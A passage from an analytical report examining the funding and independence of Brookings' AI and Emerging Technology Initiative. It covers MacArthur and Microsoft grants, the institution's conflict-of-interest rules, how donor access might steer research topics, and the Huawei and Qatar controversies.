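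A citation shows that officials or researchers found a work useful enough to mention, but they may not have followed its advice. West's article came closest to a change in policy, because the commission cited it in a proposal, though not a final rule, when discussing the possible benefits and harms of AI-generated political advertisements. The open-source paper is the only publication in the table that clearly belongs to the initiative. The safety report that cites it reviews research and cannot set policy.

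Tabassi's best-documented effect on AI policy is still the AI Risk Management Framework, which predates the move to Brookings and so is not the initiative's work.

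## Is the work independent of its funders?

There is no public evidence that a funder has changed a conclusion in the initiative's work, and one of the initiative's papers criticises two Brookings donors. Brookings has strong rules against donors dictating conclusions, but those rules do much less to stop donors from influencing which subjects scholars study. Brookings also doesn't always remind its audience of a donor's role when that donor appears in its work.

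The MacArthur Foundation is the largest known funder of the AIET Initiative. Its page *Brookings Institution* lists a 2025 grant of $2 million over two years for the initiative itself, which probably explains most of the jump in MacArthur's giving in late 2025. Spread evenly, the grant comes to $1 million a year, at least four times what Microsoft could have given in fiscal year 2025. It is also large compared with the $1.6 million that Brookings spent on all its "Institutional Initiatives" that year, though some of the AIET Initiative's costs probably fall under other headings.

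A programme that relies this heavily on one grant has a reason to keep the funder happy. But MacArthur doesn't sell AI, and it seems to have paid most of the grant early, so its main leverage now is the decision whether to renew. Brookings received at least $2 million from MacArthur between July and December 2025. The only other 2025 grant on the foundation's page is $500,000 for the Center for Technology Innovation, so at least $1.5 million of the initiative's grant had presumably arrived by the end of the year.

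### How money can influence research indirectly

Donors can influence research by choosing which questions to fund, so they have less need to ask for particular answers. MacArthur gave Brookings $40,000 in 2022 for a framework for "anti-racist" AI policy, and the Ford Foundation's *Core support for AI and labor initiative* records a $400,000 grant in March 2025 for work on AI and labour. Both are reasonable subjects, but a Brookings scholar who would rather study competition in cloud computing has to find another funder or use general support.

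Think tanks and companies can find shared interests before anyone discusses a gift. Inside Philanthropy's *The Fall of the Think Tank* describes think tanks looking for overlap between their research interests and those of corporate donors. Tom Hamburger and Alexander Becker examined Brookings' relations with its donors in a 2014 Washington Post report, which Philanthropy Daily discussed and News Sniffer preserves. A partner at a lobbying firm told them that money could get a think tank to pay attention to a subject but couldn't buy its opinion or its findings. Officials at Brookings likewise told them that donors have no say in the outcome of research. That doesn't rule out donors having some say in its subject.

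Brookings' main rule is that scholars keep final authority over their work, including its "methodology, analysis, conclusions, and presentation". Staff may not promote a donor's interests. According to its *Donor guidelines*, Brookings also reviews the terms of every gift and refuses to do proprietary research. These rules apply to gifts one at a time. If ten companies each paid for a sound project on the benefits of AI and nobody paid for one on the companies' market power, every gift could pass review and the research as a whole would still be lopsided.

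The initiative shifted from proposing rules in its early years to measuring AI systems under Elham Tabassi. She came from NIST, where she worked on measuring AI, and that is enough to explain the shift, though AI companies may well prefer research on testing to demands for new laws. MacArthur's description of its grant lists five areas of work, including democracy, the economy and international relations, and doesn't single out measurement.

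Money can also affect who does the research. A donor might support a project because it likes the scholar in charge, or an author might have a financial tie to a company with a stake in the subject. The first is hard to regulate, since donors are supposed to value the scholars they support. Brookings' *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025) addresses the second. Employees and resident scholars need written approval before they can hold a "material interest" in an organisation that directly funds their work, and they can't accept speaking fees from such an organisation. They also need approval for paid consulting related to their Brookings duties, and for any outside activity related to those duties that pays more than $15,000.

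The policy's definition of a material interest covers jobs, payments and debts, but it covers ownership only above 5 percent of an organisation. A scholar with $500,000 of Microsoft shares would fall far below that threshold. The policy's general ban on acting under a conflict of interest could still apply, but only if someone decided that the shares created a conflict.

Brookings applies a lower threshold to outside authors. Its *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Policy for Outside Contributors* (2025) requires them to declare interests worth more than $10,000, including shares of any size, in any organisation the work could affect. They must also declare who paid for the work and whether any outside party had a right to review it. However, they declare all this to Brookings, which decides what to tell readers.

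Brookings also invites its donor groups to private events, scholar briefings and conference calls, according to its FAQs. This access can influence research even if donors apply no pressure. A company's policy staff might hear about a project early, offer useful data and explain why a proposed rule would be hard to follow. People harmed by the company's software would rarely get the same chance. Brookings staff may accept gifts worth up to $150 in total from outside parties they deal with, but the limit doesn't cover reasonable meals and travel for Brookings business, including meetings with donors.

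There is some evidence that donors' access has mattered elsewhere at Brookings. In 2016 Eric Lipton and Brooke Williams reported in The New York Times that think tanks had discussed likely conclusions with donors before finishing the research, and had shown them drafts. Their main example was Brookings' Metropolitan Policy Program, now Brookings Metro, according to Truthdig's *Are Think Tanks as Independent as We Think?* Brookings (2016) replied that the reporters had failed to address a basic principle of the institution, and that it had strong policies to avoid conflicts of interest. Its current rules forbid staff to let outsiders influence their recommendations. The published summary doesn't expressly forbid showing a donor a draft, though, and a donor's factual correction would often be hard to distinguish from influence.

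The last possibility is self-censorship. Suppose a scholar on a two-year grant cuts a critical paragraph because the funder will soon decide whether to renew it. Brookings promises in its guidelines to defend scholars "even if funders disagree with their findings", and it has an anonymous channel for reporting misconduct. Neither would help here, because the funder would have no finding to dispute and nobody would have any misconduct to report. Nothing suggests that this has happened at the initiative, but self-censorship would leave almost no trace.

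### The open-source paper and its treatment of Microsoft

Alex Engler's 2021 paper on open-source software is the best evidence that the initiative's authors can criticise donors. Brookings published it with a note naming Google and Facebook as general donors. Engler argues that the two companies strengthened their position by giving away their deep-learning tools, TensorFlow and PyTorch. Anyone could use the tools, but the companies kept control because Google employees made up the overwhelming majority of TensorFlow's most prolific contributors, and almost all of PyTorch's core developers worked at Facebook. Universities then trained students on the tools, which gave both companies a supply of engineers who already knew their systems. Engler calls the companies' talk of "democratizing" technology euphemistic and wants discussions of competition policy to take into account how the companies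 benefit from open-sourcing these tools.

A donor with control over the text would probably have objected to that. Google and Facebook gave Brookings more than Microsoft did in the second half of 2019, so offending them could have put significant funding at risk.

But neither company was a known funder of the initiative. Microsoft was, and Engler criticizes it less. Outside the funding statement, Engler mentions Microsoft twice, once to list its Fairlearn software among tools that help developers find and reduce bias, and once to name it with Google and IBM as companies exerting influence through standards bodies. The second mention is a mild criticism at most. Engler's examples of companies whose data and networks keep competitors out are Google, Facebook and Amazon.

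The paper also doesn't mention GitHub, the website where programmers store and share most open-source code, including TensorFlow and PyTorch. Microsoft had bought GitHub in 2018, and a paper about corporate control of open-source software should have mentioned the purchase.

There is a good innocent explanation for why the paper criticizes Microsoft's rivals. Engler's argument about competition concerns deep-learning tools, and Microsoft didn't have a leading one in 2021 because it had already stopped developing its own competitor to TensorFlow. An author with no connection to Microsoft could easily have written the same paper. Still, because the paper criticizes Microsoft's rivals, it is strong evidence that Brookings' general donors had no veto but only weak evidence about the initiative's own funder.

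Engler also writes favourably about two other donors, praising a research programme on AI fairness that the National Science Foundation ran with Amazon and recommending more public and charitable money for open-source tools of this kind. The funding statement names both donors, so a careful reader can take the connection into account. This is close to the recommendation in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Transparency* (2021) that think tanks disclose when a funder could benefit from a piece of research, even if it didn't pay for that research.

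### The hiring paper and a Microsoft researcher

Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas wrote the initiative's paper on hiring algorithms, which Brookings published in 2019. Barocas is now a senior principal researcher at Microsoft's New York laboratory, according to Microsoft Research's *Solon Barocas*, and teaches at Cornell University. If he already worked for Microsoft in 2019, an employee of the initiative's funder co-wrote the paper.

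Barocas had probably joined Microsoft by the time the Brookings paper came out. World Science Festival's *Solon Barocas*, a biography that seems to date from 2018, lists Cornell as his only current employer. But the Brookings paper drew on *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019), a study with four authors that first appeared in June 2019. In that study, his affiliation has a different mark from the one his three co-authors share. This fits a move to Microsoft by the middle of 2019 but doesn't prove one.

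Neither the body of the Brookings paper nor its funding statement mentions Barocas's connection with Microsoft. A job title beside his name would have been the natural place to disclose it, but readers would still have had to connect that themselves with the statement at the end that Microsoft supported the initiative. Under the 2025 rules, outside authors would have to report a Microsoft salary on the disclosure form if the company had an interest in the subject, but Brookings could still decide not to publish that information.

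The paper does not read like a defence of the technology industry. Raghavan and Barocas warn that hiring software can reproduce the bias in an employer's past decisions, and that its makers disclose little about how they build or test it. They doubt that a company should be able to defend a discriminatory algorithm just by showing that it predicts job performance, since the measure of performance may itself be biased. They point out that software can select men and women at equal rates and still judge one group much less accurately. If legislators acted on these points, companies that sell AI for hiring would face more work and legal risk.

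Raghavan and Barocas don't mention LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns and which sells recruiting services. That omission is easier to explain than the absence of GitHub from Engler's paper, because Raghavan and Barocas concentrate on tools that screen applicants, while LinkedIn is better known for helping employers find them. Their paper also names few companies.

Two papers are enough to show that scholars at the initiative can criticize donors, but not how often they avoid it, because somebody chose to write both papers and Brookings chose to publish them. A single omission, such as the missing sentence about GitHub, could be chance, so a pattern of omissions across dozens of papers would be more informative than either paper.

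### A podcast with a funder

In November 2026 Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation, interviewed Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, on Brookings' *TechTank* podcast. The episode, *Who decides the future of AI?*, covered how to create an inclusive future for AI and "funding AI for all".

Dhar's foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, funds Turner Lee's own work. Its *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* lists a 2025 grant of $350,000 to Brookings for the AI Equity Lab, which Turner Lee created and leads, according to Brookings. The lab brings together experts on AI in fields such as education and health care. It also aims to make neglected experts more visible to officials and journalists, so the grant also affects which experts policymakers hear from.

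Neither Brookings' podcast listing nor the short summary on the episode's web page mentions the grant, though the listing gives Dhar's position at the foundation. Turner Lee or Dhar may have mentioned it in the conversation. Brookings promises in its guidelines to acknowledge a funder whose money made a particular report or event possible, and there is no sign that McGovern paid for the episode. Brookings could therefore have followed its own rule and still left listeners unaware that the host was interviewing a funder, though one sentence in the description would have told them.

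The episode came from the Center for Technology Innovation, not from the AIET Initiative. The McGovern grant, too, was for the centre's work.

### Huawei and Qatar

Two controversies at Brookings involved people who were important to the initiative, but neither was about the initiative itself.

In December 2018 Isaac Stone Fish wrote in The Washington Post about gifts to Brookings from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Huawei gave at least $300,000 over two years through FutureWei, a US subsidiary. Stone Fish drew attention to a 2017 paper by Darrell West on technology for "safe cities", such as cameras and sensors for the police, which Huawei sells. West wrote the paper before the initiative existed but then took charge of the initiative's work on AI governance, so a reader who thought the gifts had affected West's judgement would have had reason to look closely at that work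 too. Brookings' general answer to such criticism is that no donor influences its research.

Brookings now reviews money from outside the United States with particular care. It considers, among other things, whether the funder supports democracy and independent research, and it requires foreign funders to accept its independence rules. Brookings also publishes separate answers to questions about foreign funding. It isn't clear from the guidelines whether a foreign company's American subsidiary would get the same review.

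The other controversy ended John Allen's presidency. In June 2022 the Associated Press reported on a court filing in which an FBI agent alleged that Allen had secretly lobbied US officials for Qatar in 2017, when Qatar's neighbours were blockading it. Brookings put Allen on leave and told staff that the institution was not under investigation. He resigned within days. Allen denied ever working as an agent of Qatar and said he had been trying to prevent a war that would have endangered American troops. In January 2023 his lawyer said the Justice Department had closed the inquiry and would not bring charges.

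The events in the filing took place before Allen became president of Brookings and more than a year before he started the initiative. Nobody alleged that Qatar had paid for the initiative or had tried to influence research on AI. But Qatar had been a major donor to Brookings as a whole, and Brookings had defended its foreign funding years earlier. In 2014, Allen's predecessor, Strobe Talbott, called foreign funding "a valid issue for debate" in The New Republic's *Brookings President*, but argued that good rules could protect scholars' work.

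Brookings's conflict-of-interest policy, as revised in July 2025, requires staff to get written approval to advise any government, even without pay. If Brookings's president wants to do so, the chairs of the board of trustees decide after consulting the chair of its audit committee. A case like Allen's would then reach the trustees early, provided that the president told them.

### Comparison with other think tanks

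In January 2025, the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, launched a database of think-tank funding from foreign governments, the US government and military contractors. By the institute's count, Brookings received about $17 million from foreign governments over five years, more than any other large American think tank except the Atlantic Council. That is roughly $3.4 million a year, consistent with Brookings' statement that foreign governments typically provide less than 5 percent of its funding.

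The database isn't much help with the AIET Initiative, whose known funders are a software company and a private foundation. It also counts how much money was given without testing whether the money changed anyone's findings. A think tank could take a lot from a government and still criticise it freely, or take a little from a company and avoid writing about its business.

It is harder to learn who funds the AIET Initiative than who funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that also works on AI. CSET started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, which publishes its grants, but it depended on one funder far more than Brookings is known to. Brookings does disclose more than the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank that works on AI, because its donor lists include dollar ranges.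 ITIF, which gets much of its support from companies, names its supporters but doesn't publish what each one gives.

Most public information about the purpose of gifts to Brookings comes from the donors. MacArthur, Ford and McGovern each publish the amount and purpose of their grants, which is how the $2 million for the initiative became public. The only public information about the purpose of Microsoft's funding is the sentence at the end of two papers.
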